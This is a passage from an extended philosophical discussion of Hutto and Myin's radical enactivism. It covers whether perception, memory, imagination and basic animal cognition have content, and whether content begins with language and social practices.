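Hutto and colleagues suggest what this might be. They deny that basic minds give fixed responses to fixed triggers, and illustrate this with a story about a *Sphex* wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes inside to inspect, then comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One observer reportedly got a wasp to repeat this 40 times. Philosophers have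 often told the story to show how mechanical insects are. But Fred Keijzer, who studied how cognitive scientists use the story, found that they kept repeating it despite evidence that these wasps behave differently depending on their species and circumstances, and can sometimes start doing something new.

The corrected story answers the charge of behaviourism well, at least if behaviourism means that animals respond to each stimulus in a fixed way, but it doesn't answer Matthen's objection. A wasp may adjust flexibly to a moving cricket, as a wrestler does to his opponent. This flexibility makes it more natural to say that an animal is pursuing something, but a critic will say that this is because flexible animals seem to keep track of what they pursue. Hutto and Myin can accept that these animals do keep track. They must then explain how a wasp keeps track of a cricket without anything in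 her specifying where it is, and they will again have to describe changes in her that correspond to the cricket's position.

### Four definitions of content

How far the objection succeeds depends on how broadly one uses "content". In the broadest sense, anything that can succeed or fail has content. A narrower sense requires a target that something can miss, which is roughly what the five steps rely on. Defenders of modest content usually require an inner state that can match something in the world well or badly, such as the place cells that a rat may use as a map. Hutto and Myin (2017) use the narrowest sense. The table applies all four senses to a heart, a frog, a rat and a person.

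| | It can succeed or fail | It has a target it can miss | It has an inner state that can match the world well or badly | It takes things to be a way they might not be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A heart that stops | Content: it has failed to pump | No content: it isn't directed at anything | No content | No content |
| A frog that strikes at a pellet | Content: the strike brings no food | Content: the frog has missed | Disputed: Millikan finds a false signal, Hutto and Myin only a failed correlation | No content, according to Hutto and Myin |
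| A rat heading for yesterday's well | Content: it finds no chocolate | Content: the rat has missed | Content, if its place cells work as a map | Disputed: it depends on whether using a map counts as taking things to be some way |
| Ava saying that the milk is off when it is fine | Content: she misinforms people | Content: she is wrong about the milk | Content, if her belief counts as such a state | Content: she takes the milk to be off |

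The plausibility of radical enactivism varies greatly across the four columns. If failure or a missed target is enough for content, the view is false, because Hutto and Myin themselves say that the frog has missed. If content requires an inner match, the view is partly an empirical claim about how brains work, and the rat is a serious problem for it. The view is much easier to defend on the narrowest definition, but it would be nearly trivial if "taking things to be some way" just meant making a claim, since nobody thinks that frogs make claims.

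Some human speech and thought is also hard to fit under the narrowest definition. Ava might ask whether the milk is off, and her question has content although she doesn't take the milk to be off or not off. Raleigh makes the same point about wondering whether something is so. Hutto and Myin could reply that questions get their content from the claims that would answer them, which would fit their view that content begins with claims. But a definition that covers questions and desires only through their connection with claims already presupposes that claims come first, and a critic who begins with maps or bee dances has no reason to accept it.

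### The charge that the dispute is verbal

Piccinini noticed the danger of triviality early on. In *Radicalizing Enactivism?* he complains that Hutto and Myin won't count anything as representation if it falls short of what language can do, even if Dretske's or Millikan's theory explains it. Cognitive scientists call such things representations. Because Hutto and Myin dislike this usage, Piccinini asks whether they would be happier with the word "schmepresentations".

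Hutto answered that he and Myin were arguing about content, not about the word "representation". They chose content because they took it to be what representational theories have in common, and they didn't want to police a word that cognitive scientists use in so many conflicting ways. Hutto conceded that if someone gave up content and kept the word, the remaining argument would be more or less purely semantic. But this concession doesn't apply to Piccinini, who thinks that animals do have content, though of a lesser kind than that of people who can talk.

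Hutto also argued, more generally, that the word "representation" can mislead us in the same way that "theory of mind" does in the debate about whether people have one. Psychologists sometimes use "theory of mind" for the ability to understand other people, and sometimes for one explanation of that ability, namely that people rely on something like a theory. The claim that people have a theory of mind is trivial in the first sense but may be false in the second. Similarly, if "representation" just means whatever enables a rat to find its way home, then of course rats have representations, but saying so doesn't explain how they get home.

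This good warning applies equally to "content". A critic who calls the frog's success condition a content has so far only redescribed the frog. To show that the frog has content in a sense that helps explain anything, she would have to point to something that varies with the success condition and affects what the frog does, as the activity in its visual system seems to. But if Hutto and Myin insist that such activity isn't content because it makes no claim, they are only refusing to use the word, which doesn't settle the dispute either.

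Raleigh finds more evidence that the two sides are close. Hutto and Myin often accept a rival theory almost entirely and reject only its talk of representation. In their second book they say that neural activity is sensitive to information but doesn't pick it up, and that the brain exploits map-like properties but doesn't consult a map. They call this "a significant theoretical difference", while admitting that their disagreement with representationalists is "refined". They also quote the physicist Richard Feynman's remark that a very small effect sometimes requires a profound change in our ideas. Raleigh replies that most small differences turn out not to matter, and that Hutto and Myin must show that this one does. He adds that if the dispute is verbal, representationalists can't be as deeply confused as Hutto and Myin say.

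In his comments on Hutto and Myin's posts, Sachs suggests a compromise based on Huw Price's distinction between e-representations, which keep track of features of the environment, and i-representations, which belong to the practice of giving and asking for reasons. Philosophers would let neuroscientists go on talking about representations and just put an "e-" in front of the word. Hutto and Myin treat Price as an ally, but Sachs points out in a comment on another post that they seem committed to saying he is wrong about e-representations, because on their view there aren't any. If they accepted the prefix, they would keep their distinction between frogs and speakers and give up only the claim that frogs represent nothing.

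In *Arguing about representation*, Rowlands (2017) says that the question whether cognition requires representations is probably spurious, and that trying to answer it has no practical or theoretical use. Hutto and Myin replied in *Much ado about nothing?* (2018). They take him to argue that it is arbitrary which properties something must have to count as a mental representation, and they agree that this makes the general question pointless. But they think the debate becomes substantive once people stipulate which notion of representation they mean. They choose what they call the canonical notion, on which mental states are intensional, so that believing that Hesperus is shining differs from believing that Phosphorus is. They argue that a theory without such states can explain everything that needs explaining while assuming less, and that accepting it would revolutionize the sciences of the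 mind.

Stipulating a notion of content makes the question clear, but it also changes whom Hutto and Myin are arguing with. Fodor thought that even basic cognition involves representations in the canonical sense, so he would have a real disagreement with them about frogs. Millikan disagrees with them much less, because she explains the difference between believing something about Hesperus and believing it about Phosphorus without giving the two beliefs different contents. Coelho Mollo and Matthen don't need the canonical notion to say that a rat's map or a robot's reading of a distance can be wrong. In 2013 Hutto and Myin wanted to deny basic minds even modest kinds of content. If they now deny only the canonical kind, most of these critics can agree with them about frogs and still say that frogs have content of a more modest kind.

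## Whether perception, imagination and memory need accuracy conditions

When a frog strikes at a pellet or a dog runs from a vacuum cleaner, the animal is doing something that can fail. Perception, imagination and memory can seem to go wrong even when nobody is trying to do anything. In an example adapted from Kiverstein and Rietveld's *Reconceiving representation-hungry cognition* (2018), Ava lies in bed and pictures the kitchen of her childhood home with blue walls, but the walls were green. Her memory seems to be wrong, although nothing she is doing has failed. Such cases are harder for Hutto and Myin than the frog case, because a success condition may not explain what has gone wrong.

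### Experience and the judgements it prompts

Hutto and Myin attribute this kind of error to judgements. In a passage that Noë quotes, they say that experience itself is neither accurate nor inaccurate and can only "incline or prompt" beliefs, which may be false. When Ava looks at the Müller-Lyer lines and says that one is longer, her statement is false, but on their view her experience is not inaccurate.

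According to Roberts, Hutto and Myin reject the usual view that misperceiving something is misrepresenting it because they think this view gives experience a content that is propositional, open to introspection, and dependent on sophisticated powers of interpretation. This is a fair objection to someone who thinks that seeing a line means silently asserting its length, but it doesn't affect Burge, who thinks perceptual content is more like a picture. Roberts complains that without accuracy conditions Hutto and Myin can hardly distinguish illusions from ordinary experiences, even in adults.

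Hutto and Myin might answer that an experience is illusory if it inclines the perceiver to judge falsely about what she sees. People who know about an illusion can still have this inclination and resist it. But an animal that makes no judgements could then never have an illusion. For animals, Hutto and Myin would have to define illusions by their effect on behaviour, and there is some evidence that people's actions towards a thing do not always match how it looks to them.

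### Flicking magnets off a hollow face

The inside of a face mask usually looks like an ordinary face that sticks out, even to people who know it is hollow. In *Dissociation of perception and action unmasked by the hollow-face illusion*, Króliczak, Heard and colleagues (2006) tested whether people's hands go to where such a face seems to be or to where it is. They fixed two masks to an upright plate, a normal one that stood out in front of the plate and a hollow one that receded behind it. On each trial, a small magnet was on the cheek or the forehead. The forehead magnet was 5.5 centimetres in front of the plate on the normal mask and 5.5 centimetres behind it on the hollow one.

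At arm's length, seeing with both eyes tends to destroy the illusion, so the experimenters used a lens to blur the vision in one eye. They also lit the hollow mask from below to make its shadows resemble those of a normal face lit from above. Eight people looked at a mask for three seconds. In separate blocks of trials, they marked the magnet's position on paper, pointed to it slowly, or flicked it off as fast as they could. During the hand movements, their goggles turned opaque as soon as the finger left its starting point, so they couldn't correct their aim by sight.

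With the hollow mask, people drew the magnet in front of the plate, and their slow pointing ended in front of the plate too. Their flicks went to where the magnet really was, which for a magnet on the forehead was about seven centimetres behind where they saw it. The flicks to the two masks followed different paths from the start, so people weren't aiming at the apparent position and then correcting themselves. Króliczak and colleagues explain the results with the theory that the brain has one visual system for conscious perception and another for controlling fast movements.

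The flicks aimed at the hollow mask went to the right depth on average, but they missed the magnet about half the time. In the slow pointing task, the experimenters asked people to point to where they saw the magnet. Someone who followed the misleading appearance and stopped in front of the plate had therefore succeeded at the task, even though the magnet was behind it. So if the hollow face looks the wrong shape, the reason can't simply be that some action has failed.

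The fast flicks fit Hutto and Myin's view, because people's hands found the right depth without relying on how the mask looked. But Hutto and Myin still have to explain what is wrong with how it looked. Someone who knows that the mask is hollow doesn't judge that it sticks out, so she has made no false judgement. They can correctly say that she would go wrong if she trusted her eyes, but she would go wrong because the mask looks convex and isn't, and most people mean that mismatch when they call an experience inaccurate.

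Other researchers doubt that perception and action are so separate. Using a virtual mask, Hartung and colleagues had earlier found that the illusion distorted both pointing and spoken estimates of distance. Hoffmann and Sebald (2007) mention speed as one possible explanation for the conflicting results, since pointing took more than three times as long as flicking in the experiment with the magnets. Króliczak and colleagues had suggested that the fast movements relied on vergence, the angle at which the two eyes turn towards each other. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, measured vergence in nine people who saw the illusion. Their eyes turned towards the apparent position of the nose, though only about half as far as they did for a normal face, which makes it less likely that vergence guided the accurate flicks.

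The best-known evidence for the two systems comes from the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks smaller when large circles surround it and larger when small ones do. In 1995 Aglioti and colleagues reported that the illusion changed people's judgements of the disc's size but not how wide they opened their fingers to grasp it. Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues, in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, repeated the experiment in four laboratories with 144 people and found that the illusion does affect grasping. They also ruled out the explanation that people were only steering their fingers around the surrounding circles. But Whitwell, Garach and colleagues (2023), in *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion*, maintain that the illusion has little effect on grasping, and *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping* reports a separation between the two for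 two other illusions.

Judging and grasping may depend on one visual system or two, but Hutto and Myin face a difficulty either way. If there is one system, Ava says the disc is large and opens her fingers too wide for the same reason, and it is natural to think that reason is a single inaccurate estimate of its size. If there are two, the disc's appearance can be misleading even when she grasps it successfully, so we cannot use her success to judge whether the appearance is accurate.

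Hutto and Myin can still object that the participants were adults answering questions, as they can to Ernst and Banks's experiment on sight and touch. As Facchin explains in *Is radically enactive imagination really contentless?*, they hold that perception becomes content-involving when people make perceptual judgements, so the same process can be basic in one setting and not in another. An experiment on instructed adults therefore can't refute them. But this leaves them able to say only that an animal under an illusion responds to one sort of thing as it usually responds to another.

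### Whether prediction error is inaccuracy

According to predictive processing, a theory of how the brain works, perception itself depends on detecting errors. The brain uses a model of the world to predict the signals that will arrive from the senses. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* defines prediction error as the difference between the prediction and the actual input. In the simplest case, if $\hat{s}$ is the predicted strength of a signal and $s$ its actual strength, the error is

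$$\varepsilon = s - \hat{s}$$

If the model predicts a strength of 40 at some point and the eye delivers 55, the error is 15, which the brain reduces by revising its model. In an example from the philosopher Andy Clark's post *Surfing Uncertainty*, someone who sees a steaming cup of coffee on the desk sees what the brain's best guess presents once it has settled.

A second way to reduce the error is to move so that the predicted signals arrive. Facchin points out that the two ways have different directions of fit, with perceiving like the detective's list and acting like the husband's.

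Prediction error resembles a measure of inaccuracy in that it has a size and the brain uses it to improve later predictions. But it measures the difference between a prediction and a sensory signal, not between a prediction and the cup on the desk, so a small error doesn't guarantee an accurate perception. In the hollow-mask illusion, for example, people see the inside of a mask as a face that sticks out. The usual explanation is that their knowledge of faces outweighs the evidence from their two eyes. In predictive processing terms, the brain has settled on the wrong guess because that guess leaves the least error overall. Someone who thinks that predictions have content may reply that they are still accurate or inaccurate about the signals. Hutto and Myin can answer that a prediction fails to match a signal in the way a key fails to fit a lock, without being inaccurate about it.

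Hutto and Myin distinguish contentful predictions from contentless anticipations, or "embodied expectations". When Ava tells a friend that the bus will be late, she makes a prediction that may be false. When she goes downstairs in the dark and steps down hard at the bottom, her leg is ready for another stair that isn't there. On their view, her leg is ready for something that doesn't happen, but it isn't wrong about the number of stairs. Hutto (2018) argues in *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game* that predictive processing can unite rival approaches to the mind only if it gives up Clark's representational version of it.

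*Of Bayes and Bullets* supports part of this view. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, has long helped to aim artillery. The paper observes that a targeting computer uses the theorem without believing anything, and proposes replacing "belief" and "inference" in descriptions of the brain with words like "targeting" and "guiding". This is a good reason not to infer beliefs from Bayesian mathematics, but a weaker reason to give up accuracy conditions, because a gun's range setting can be wrong by 200 metres. Hutto and Myin would have to say that the setting gets its meaning from the gunners.

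In *Getting into predictive processing's great guessing game*, a commentary that shares its title with Hutto's paper, Piekarski (2017) argues that no line divides the two kinds of prediction. In predictive processing, the brain's model has many levels, and predictions at lower levels may depend on the content of predictions at higher ones. But depending on something with content isn't the same as having content. A doorbell may ring because a visitor believes someone is at home, but the ring doesn't mean that someone is at home. Piekarski also concedes that satisfaction conditions alone don't solve the hard problem of content.

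Thompson accepts that there are anticipations without inner predictions, but doesn't see why they should lack a mode of presentation. Ava's leg is ready for a stair at a certain depth and moment, which is more specific than simply being ready. This readiness can also fit the stair more or less well, since a floor two centimetres lower than she expected would jolt her less than one ten centimetres lower. Still, success conditions account for this case quite well, because her leg prepares her for a landing and the preparation suits what happens next to some degree. One can call this degree of fit accuracy, but the theory explains her stumble without appealing to accuracy.

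Gärtner and Clowes, in *Enactivism, Radical Enactivism and Predictive Processing* (2017), ask what, if anything, radical enactivism adds to predictive processing. In a case like this, radical enactivism mostly removes a description. It needs to do more when what someone anticipates isn't there at all.

### Images used in planning

Suppose someone living before there was language wants to make a stone blade. He pictures how one stone would break if he struck it with another, and chooses his stones accordingly. Hutto and Myin accept that early toolmakers may have used sensory images in this way, but deny that the images had content. The obvious objection is that an image can't help him plan unless it can fit or fail to fit the stone. If he pictures a sharp edge but the stone would crumble, his image seems to be wrong even before he strikes.

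Lawrence Shapiro called contentless imagining inconceivable. Hutto answered in *Overly enactive imagination?* that there is no naturalistically respectable way to rule it out just by analysing concepts. He also adapted Peter Langland-Hassan's proposal about how an image gets its correctness conditions. Suppose Ava pictures a big silver arch. She is wrong if she uses the image to judge what the Arc de Triomphe looks like, because the arch isn't silver, but she may be right if she uses it to judge what the arch would look like in silver. Hutto and Myin conclude that the correctness conditions come from the judgement, not the image.

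Langland-Hassan, as Facchin notes, draws a different conclusion. He thinks the image already has a content, something like "a big silver arch", which Ava's attitude makes more specific. This seems the better reading, because her image is of something silver in both cases, and that is why it is right for one purpose and wrong for the other. Raleigh's drawing of a house also represented the same building whatever people used it for. Hutto and Myin can say that the image merely resembles a silver arch, or reuses the responses that a silver arch would produce. But a contentless resemblance then determines which judgements the image makes true or false, so it does nearly everything that Langland-Hassan wanted content to do.

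Another argument starts from a 1971 experiment by Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, in which people judged whether two drawn shapes were the same. They seemed to do it by picturing one shape turning until it matched the other or clearly didn't. As Roelofs reports in *Why Imagining Requires Content*, the philosophers Lucia Foglia and Rick Grush argue that the best explanation of people's success in such tasks is that they use a mental model of the shape, and that a model of a shape represents the shape. Hutto and Myin accept for the sake of argument that people use such models, but deny that a model of a shape has to represent it. Someone who attends a function in place of an absent colleague may need to be as tall or as witty as he is, but she doesn't thereby say anything true or false about him. In their view, a model can likewise stand in for a shape by corresponding to it, without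 having content.

Roelofs is willing to accept that a person can use a model that has no content, but asks how the model comes to match the shape and goes on matching it. Someone who pictures a shape turning could easily let it shrink or grow an extra corner. If this doesn't happen, some process must be checking the image against the shape and correcting it. To make Hutto and Myin's comparison fair, Roelofs adds an attendant who dresses the stand-in to resemble the colleague and corrects her through the evening whenever she stops resembling him. It is then hard to deny that her portrayal of him can be inaccurate.

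Self-correction alone doesn't establish this, since a thermostat also corrects mismatches. But a thermostat changes the room to suit its setting, whereas the process Roelofs describes changes the image to suit the shape. An autofocus camera is a closer comparison, because it moves its lens to suit the distance of the object in front of it. Many people would say that the camera can get the distance wrong, but Hutto and Myin would say only that the lens is in a position that blurs the picture.

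*In Defence of Radically Enactive Imagination* (2022) replies that Roelofs underestimates what radical enactivists can say about basic imagining. They could, for example, appeal to further interaction. In Shepard and Metzler's task both shapes were on view, so a person whose image drifted could look again. The toolmaker can't do this if he is planning what to do with a stone he left by the river.

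Facchin argues that basic images meet the standard that Hutto and Myin set for language. He takes the utterance "Mary is left of John" as an agreed example of something with content, and uses a list from Rowlands to identify five of its features. The utterance carries information about Mary and John, and it has the function of tracking where they are or helping a hearer to do so. It can misrepresent, it belongs to a system whose parts can be recombined, and someone can use it when Mary and John are absent. Facchin thinks the images behind basic imagining have all five features. He identifies these images with the flow of predicted signals in predictive processing, which the brain can also produce when there is nothing to perceive.

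Facchin's argument is weakest on misrepresentation. He cites experiments by Marcello Costantini, Ettore Ambrosini and Corrado Sinigaglia in which people watched videos of an actor reaching for one of two objects of different sizes. When the actor's fingers took the right shape for grasping one of them, viewers looked at that object before the hand arrived. This advantage disappeared when the objects were out of the actor's reach. Facchin infers that the hand, and so the predictions that produced its movement, no longer carried information about the object. But perhaps the viewers stopped using the information, while the actor's fingers still fitted the object as well as before. Facchin also allows radical enactivists to replace "misrepresent" with "mistrack" throughout. They could then accept all five features and still say that an utterance has something more, because the speaker can take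 it back.

The toolmaker's case is stronger without the list. His blow may fail because he pictured the stone breaking where it wouldn't, or because his hand slipped. It may also succeed by luck even though his image was wrong. To improve, he must change his image after the first kind of failure and his grip after the second, but he can't tell which kind it was just from the fact that the blow failed. The explanation therefore has to include how well his image fitted the stone, separately from whether he got his blade. Hutto and Myin call this fit "correspondence". If a planner corrects his images because they don't correspond, it is hard to see what Hutto and Myin leave out by refusing to call the fit accuracy, unless accuracy requires a claim.

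### The colour of a wall

When Ava pictures her childhood kitchen, the kitchen isn't there to guide her. Kiverstein and Rietveld explain that philosophers call such cases "representation-hungry" because it seems that some state inside her has to stand in for the kitchen. A state with that function can fail to perform it. Kiverstein and Rietveld take a stand-in to present the world as being some way, so it can be accurate or inaccurate. They deny that remembering requires stand-ins, and so avoid the conclusion that it requires states with accuracy conditions. Hutto and Myin reject a different step of the argument. They allow that there may be stand-ins but deny that these have accuracy conditions.

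Hutto and Myin hold that basic remembering is a kind of simulation in which a person or animal re-enacts an earlier experience, and that the re-enactment is neither correct nor incorrect. In *The Roots of Remembering*, Hutto and Peeters describe remembering as creative and dynamic, and reject the picture of passive recollection inside the head. Part of the motive, they say, is to avoid the hard problem of content.

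Hutto and Myin think that memory acquires content through narrative. Ava learned as a child to tell people what had happened to her, and they sometimes told her that it had happened differently. When she now pictures blue walls and takes them to be the walls of her old kitchen, she is doing something she learned from those conversations, and she can be wrong even if she says nothing. The same image would not be a mistake if she were wondering how the kitchen would have looked in blue. As with the silver arch, this explains Ava's error without making basic remembering accurate or inaccurate, but it requires her memory of the kitchen to have accuracy conditions. A success condition could not replace these, since she may never act on the memory.

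Kiverstein and Rietveld want to explain even this kind of remembering without inner representations. They think cognition about absent things develops gradually out of skilled dealings with present things, and differs from those dealings mainly in how far it reaches in space and time. Remembering a house is an activity that may take days and involve old photographs, a brother who lived there too, and a family's habit of talking about its past. On their view, what looks like reasoning with inner representations is the ability to coordinate such activities with surroundings that other people have helped to arrange.

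This is a plausible description of someone trying to find out what colour the walls were. It fits Ava less well, because she is lying in the dark with no photographs and nobody to ask. Kiverstein and Rietveld could say that her picturing belongs to a longer activity, in which her brother might one day correct her. But if he does, he will be correcting a mistake she has already made, and he will be right because of the colour of the walls. Kiverstein and Rietveld don't claim to have answered every part of the challenge, and their framework doesn't yet explain this kind of error.

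Animals are the better test for Hutto and Myin, since animals don't tell stories. Suppose a dog sees someone put a biscuit under the sofa, and someone else moves it while the dog is out of the room. The dog comes back and looks under the sofa. Roelofs discusses a case like this, and sums up Hutto and Myin's view as being that such animals "can go wrong but cannot get it wrong". Now suppose a second dog also sees the biscuit put under the sofa, and nobody moves it, but the dog comes back and looks under the armchair. Both dogs fail to find the biscuit, so a success condition can't distinguish them, but only the second seems to have misremembered where it was.

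Hutto and Myin can distinguish the two dogs by their history. Seeing the biscuit left a change in the first dog that corresponds to where the biscuit was, while the change in the second dog corresponds to a different place. Calling the second dog's memory inaccurate requires the further claim that the change was supposed to correspond to where the biscuit was, and that claim may be false. If basic remembering evolved to help animals act, its function may be to get them to biscuits, and matching the past may be only a common means to that. A dog that fell on some steep stairs might be safer if it remembered them as steeper than they were, in which case its memory could succeed without being accurate.

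Hutto and Peeters could welcome this, since they already describe remembering as creative. But if a dog's remembering doesn't depend at all on how things were, it isn't clear why it counts as remembering rather than imagining or habit. If it does depend on how things were, the second dog's remembering fails to match them, whether or not the dog ever gets the biscuit.

Jan Degenaar and Myin argue that cases involving absent things can't advance the debate, because whether they require representations depends on whether more basic forms of cognition do. They are right that someone who denies that a correspondence has content when the biscuit is in view has no obvious reason to say it has content when the biscuit is hidden. But Hutto and Myin can explain the dog's success by its continuing interaction with the biscuit only while the biscuit is in view. Once it is hidden, they have to rely on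 what the dog's earlier view left behind and how well that fits the place where the biscuit was.

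## Whether content can begin with language and shared practices

On Hutto and Myin's view, Ava can be wrong about the colour of her old kitchen because she learned as a child to talk about her past. They therefore accept that they must explain how content arose in human history and how each child comes to have it. Their account builds on the work of Hutto and Satne.

### A circle and a way out of it

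Philosophers such as Haugeland and Robert Brandom had already proposed that thoughts get their content from social practices, and critics had long suspected that this was circular. Satne sets out the problem in *A Two-Step Theory of the Evolution of Human Thinking*: contentful thought develops when people take part in social practices, but taking part requires intelligence, intelligence requires intentionality, and intentionality requires content. A child who joins a game of catch, for example, seems to need to know who is playing and what the ball is for. She would then need contentful thoughts before she could join the practices that are supposed to give them to her.

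Hutto and Satne reject the last step. If there is ur-intentionality (directedness without content), a child can be directed at people and balls, and can learn from other players, before she has any thoughts with content. This removes the circle, though it doesn't yet explain how she gets from directedness to content.

Haugeland compared the main theories of intentionality to players on different bases of a baseball field. Slors (2015), in *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, explains how Hutto and Satne want to combine them. Theories based on natural selection would explain ur-intentionality, and theories based on social practices would explain how people got from there to concepts such as belief and desire. Daniel Dennett's theory would explain what it is to have a belief with content. Roughly, on his theory, Ava believes that the milk is off if describing her this way fits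 our practice of explaining and predicting what people do. Her belief is a state of Ava as a whole, not of a mechanism in her brain.

This makes it sound as if beliefs depend entirely on the observer. Slors finds an answer in Hutto and Satne's proposal. We attribute beliefs to people whose behaviour is already directed at things, and that directedness doesn't depend on anybody's description. But the directedness may determine only what a belief is about. "The cat is on the mat" and "the cat is hungry" are about the same cat, and a baby's directedness at the cat doesn't determine which of them the baby will later believe, so the social practices have to determine what is believed about the cat.

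### Learning from others without content

The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes an account in two stages. First, pairs of individuals cooperate on a shared goal, each aware that the other is attending to the same thing. Later, people think as members of a group, with conventions and institutions. Satne likes the two stages but thinks the first already assumes too much. On Tomasello's account, each partner has the goal of doing something together with the other, and each knows that the other has this goal. When their aims conflict, each reasons about what the other thinks they think. Satne objects that anyone who can represent another person's point of view in this way already seems to have the kind of content Tomasello wants to explain.

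Satne suggests a simpler beginning, in which individuals tend to do what those around them do, can coordinate their movements well enough to follow others, and are sensitive to approval and disapproval. A toddler who sees everyone else eating with a spoon tries it too, and stops banging it on the table when her father frowns. She can do both without representing a rule about spoons or her father's opinion. Satne cites evidence that babies interact with other people's faces from as early as two months, and thinks they perceive some of what others feel without having to infer it.

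### One child's path from pointing to asserting

Suppose Ava has a baby son, Tom. When the cat walks in, Tom strains towards it, and Ava looks at the cat and says "cat". After many such episodes, he points at the cat, looks round at Ava, and is pleased when she looks too. He starts to copy the word. When he says it to the neighbour's dog, Ava shakes her head and says "dog". In time he says "cat" only when there is a cat. Satne's three ingredients seem enough to explain all of this. Tom's word now goes with cats much as a monkey's eagle alarm goes with eagles.

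Myin and van den Herik (2020), in *A twofold tale of one mind*, would say that his word is specific to cats but doesn't yet specify anything, the distinction Myin drew for the songbird. They think words can specify something only where people can talk about talking, asking what a word means, whether someone should have used it, and whether what she said is true.

A year or two later, Tom says that the cat is on the mat when it is sitting beside it. Ava tells him to look again, and he corrects himself, perhaps only to please her. But one day he says that the cat is in the garden, Ava says it can't be because she shut the door, and he takes her to the window and shows her. Tom is now judging what they both said by where the cat is. Ava's approval wouldn't settle the matter, and neither would the whole family's. Myin and van den Herik require only that he understand in practice, with or without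 a theory of truth, that anyone can be mistaken, himself included, and that another look may change his mind.

Once Tom can do this, his acts can have content even when they aren't claims. If someone asks him what "red" means and he points at a red cup, his answer can be right or wrong. When he was a baby, he may have made exactly the same gesture, but it had no content then.

The hardest part of the story to explain is how Tom gets from approval to truth. Satne raises a similar problem for Tomasello, who thinks people reach an objective point of view by learning to think as a group. Someone can speak for her whole group without taking a point of view independent of it. Suppose everyone in a village says the next valley is haunted and frowns at anyone who doubts it. A tendency to conform explains why they keep saying so, but not how one of them could come to think they are all wrong. Satne's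 simpler beginning also faces this problem, since it consists mostly of conformity and approval. Tom learns the difference between approval and truth from adults who already know it, but the first people to make claims had no such teachers.

### A difference in kind without a gap

Hutto and Myin say that the path from basic to content-involving cognition has a kink but no gap. Evolution and learning do nothing extraordinary at any point, yet the result differs in kind from what came before. Myin and van den Herik compare this to chess. A toddler can copy the movement a player makes to checkmate her opponent, but the toddler hasn't checkmated anyone. The difference comes from the rules of the game and how the player learned it, not from a special ingredient in her head. Before there was chess, nobody could checkmate anyone, although people could already move small objects around and take turns.

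The philosopher Danièle Moyal-Sharrock asks why anyone should call the path "kinky" if it is continuous. She thinks language extends natural expression, as when a child who used to cry learns to say that it hurts. She also thinks animals already communicate contents, including false ones, as when small male crickets make courtship calls that suggest a larger body.

Myin and van den Herik reply that such calls are meaningful in an everyday sense but have no content. We can call a monkey's snake alarm false if a garden hose set it off. But monkeys can't question an alarm, so Myin and van den Herik think the content we attribute to it doesn't help explain what the monkeys do. They also argue that only humans build up knowledge over many generations, and they trace our libraries and calculating machines to our ability to examine what we say and think.

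This is a good reason to think that talking about talk made an enormous difference to human life, but a weaker reason to think that content began with it. Checkmate didn't exist until people invented chess. People also invented the kilogram, but animals had weight before that. A defender of modest content can say that accuracy is more like weight, and that practices of making claims allowed us to discuss accuracy but didn't create it. Myin and van den Herik answer that explaining the content of claims by an earlier content of the same kind explains nothing. That is true if we take the earlier content for granted, but Millikan tries to derive it from biological function.

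### Whether the hard problem returns for language

In *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Piccinini calls it baffling that Hutto and Myin reject representation in most of cognition but accept it in language. He says that by their own standards they must give a naturalistic account of linguistic content, but their argument implies that nobody can. Since language plainly has content, he concludes that their argument "proves too much" and that we should reject it. Shapiro and Alksnis have also argued that if the hard problem of content defeats other naturalistic theories, it defeats Hutto and Myin's as well.

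Hutto and Myin reply that the problem is impossibly hard only for naturalists who limit themselves to covariance, structural correspondence and biological function. In what they call "relaxed" naturalism, they also draw on anthropology, developmental and comparative psychology, and social neuroscience, and they don't try to reduce content to anything simpler. In the discussion under Piccinini's post, Myin gave a more specific reason for treating language differently. He denied that words get their content by corresponding in structure to some external realm. If he is right, failing to find content in such correspondences in the brain is not evidence that words lack it.

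This answers Piccinini's objection as he stated it, because Hutto and Myin never argued that nothing natural could yield content. But adding more sciences to the list doesn't explain how content arises. Psychologists who study how children learn to talk usually describe them as knowing, wanting and expecting things. If Hutto and Myin may use such descriptions without reducing them to something simpler, a neuroscientist can ask why she may not do the same when she says that a rat has a map of its maze. Hutto and Myin can reply that people hold Tom to a standard of truth, which nobody does with the rat. That difference is real, but it is a reason to deny that the rat's map has content only if content requires someone to enforce its norms.

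Thompson objects that Hutto and Myin haven't shown how symbolic practices could arise among creatures whose cognition lacks content. Sachs calls this "the big question" in a comment on their account, and recommends the philosopher Joseph Rouse's answer, which relies on niche construction, the process by which organisms change the surroundings their descendants grow up in, as beavers do when they build dams. If people communicate a little more than their parents did, their children grow up with more communication to adapt to. This could explain why symbolic practices spread and became more complicated once they existed, but not how a useful noise first became something that people could question.

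Hutto and Myin say they offer only a broad outline of an answer, and that a philosopher's job here is mostly to clear up theoretical issues and sketch plausible explanations from what the sciences have found. Myin and van den Herik mention some likely ingredients, including earlier forms of communication, a growing need to cooperate, and learning passed from one generation to the next. Donald Davidson was more pessimistic, writing in 1999 that we lack a satisfactory vocabulary for the steps between a creature without thought and a creature that thinks. Ur-intentionality supplies part of that vocabulary. It describes Tom well when he strains towards the cat, but less well on the way to the window, when he is no longer just responding to cats but may not yet have a firm grasp of truth.

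Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, argues that the main theories of mind try to explain how anything first came to represent by starting with a system that already does. Wu's objection to enactivism is milder and conditional. Wu doesn't dispute that basic cognition could be free of representation, and exempts readings of enactivism that involve no representations. The worry is that if reasoning about absent, abstract or merely possible things requires stable states that a creature uses according to their content, enactivists have to explain how those states arose and will face the same difficulty.

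Wu takes Hutto and Myin to concede this, on the grounds that they call the transition to content-involving cognition the hard problem of content. They actually use that name for a problem about deriving content from covariance, structure and function, which they think their own account avoids. But they accept that people reason about absent and possible things with content, so Wu's conditional question applies to them. Tom's case shows why it might be difficult to answer. If Ava's correction works because Tom already takes the cat to be on the mat and sees that it isn't, he had content before he learned to make claims. If it works only because he is sensitive to her disapproval, it hasn't yet taught him anything about truth. Hutto and Myin need him to move gradually from sensitivity to disapproval to having content, and they haven't described the stages in between.

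### Language as an activity

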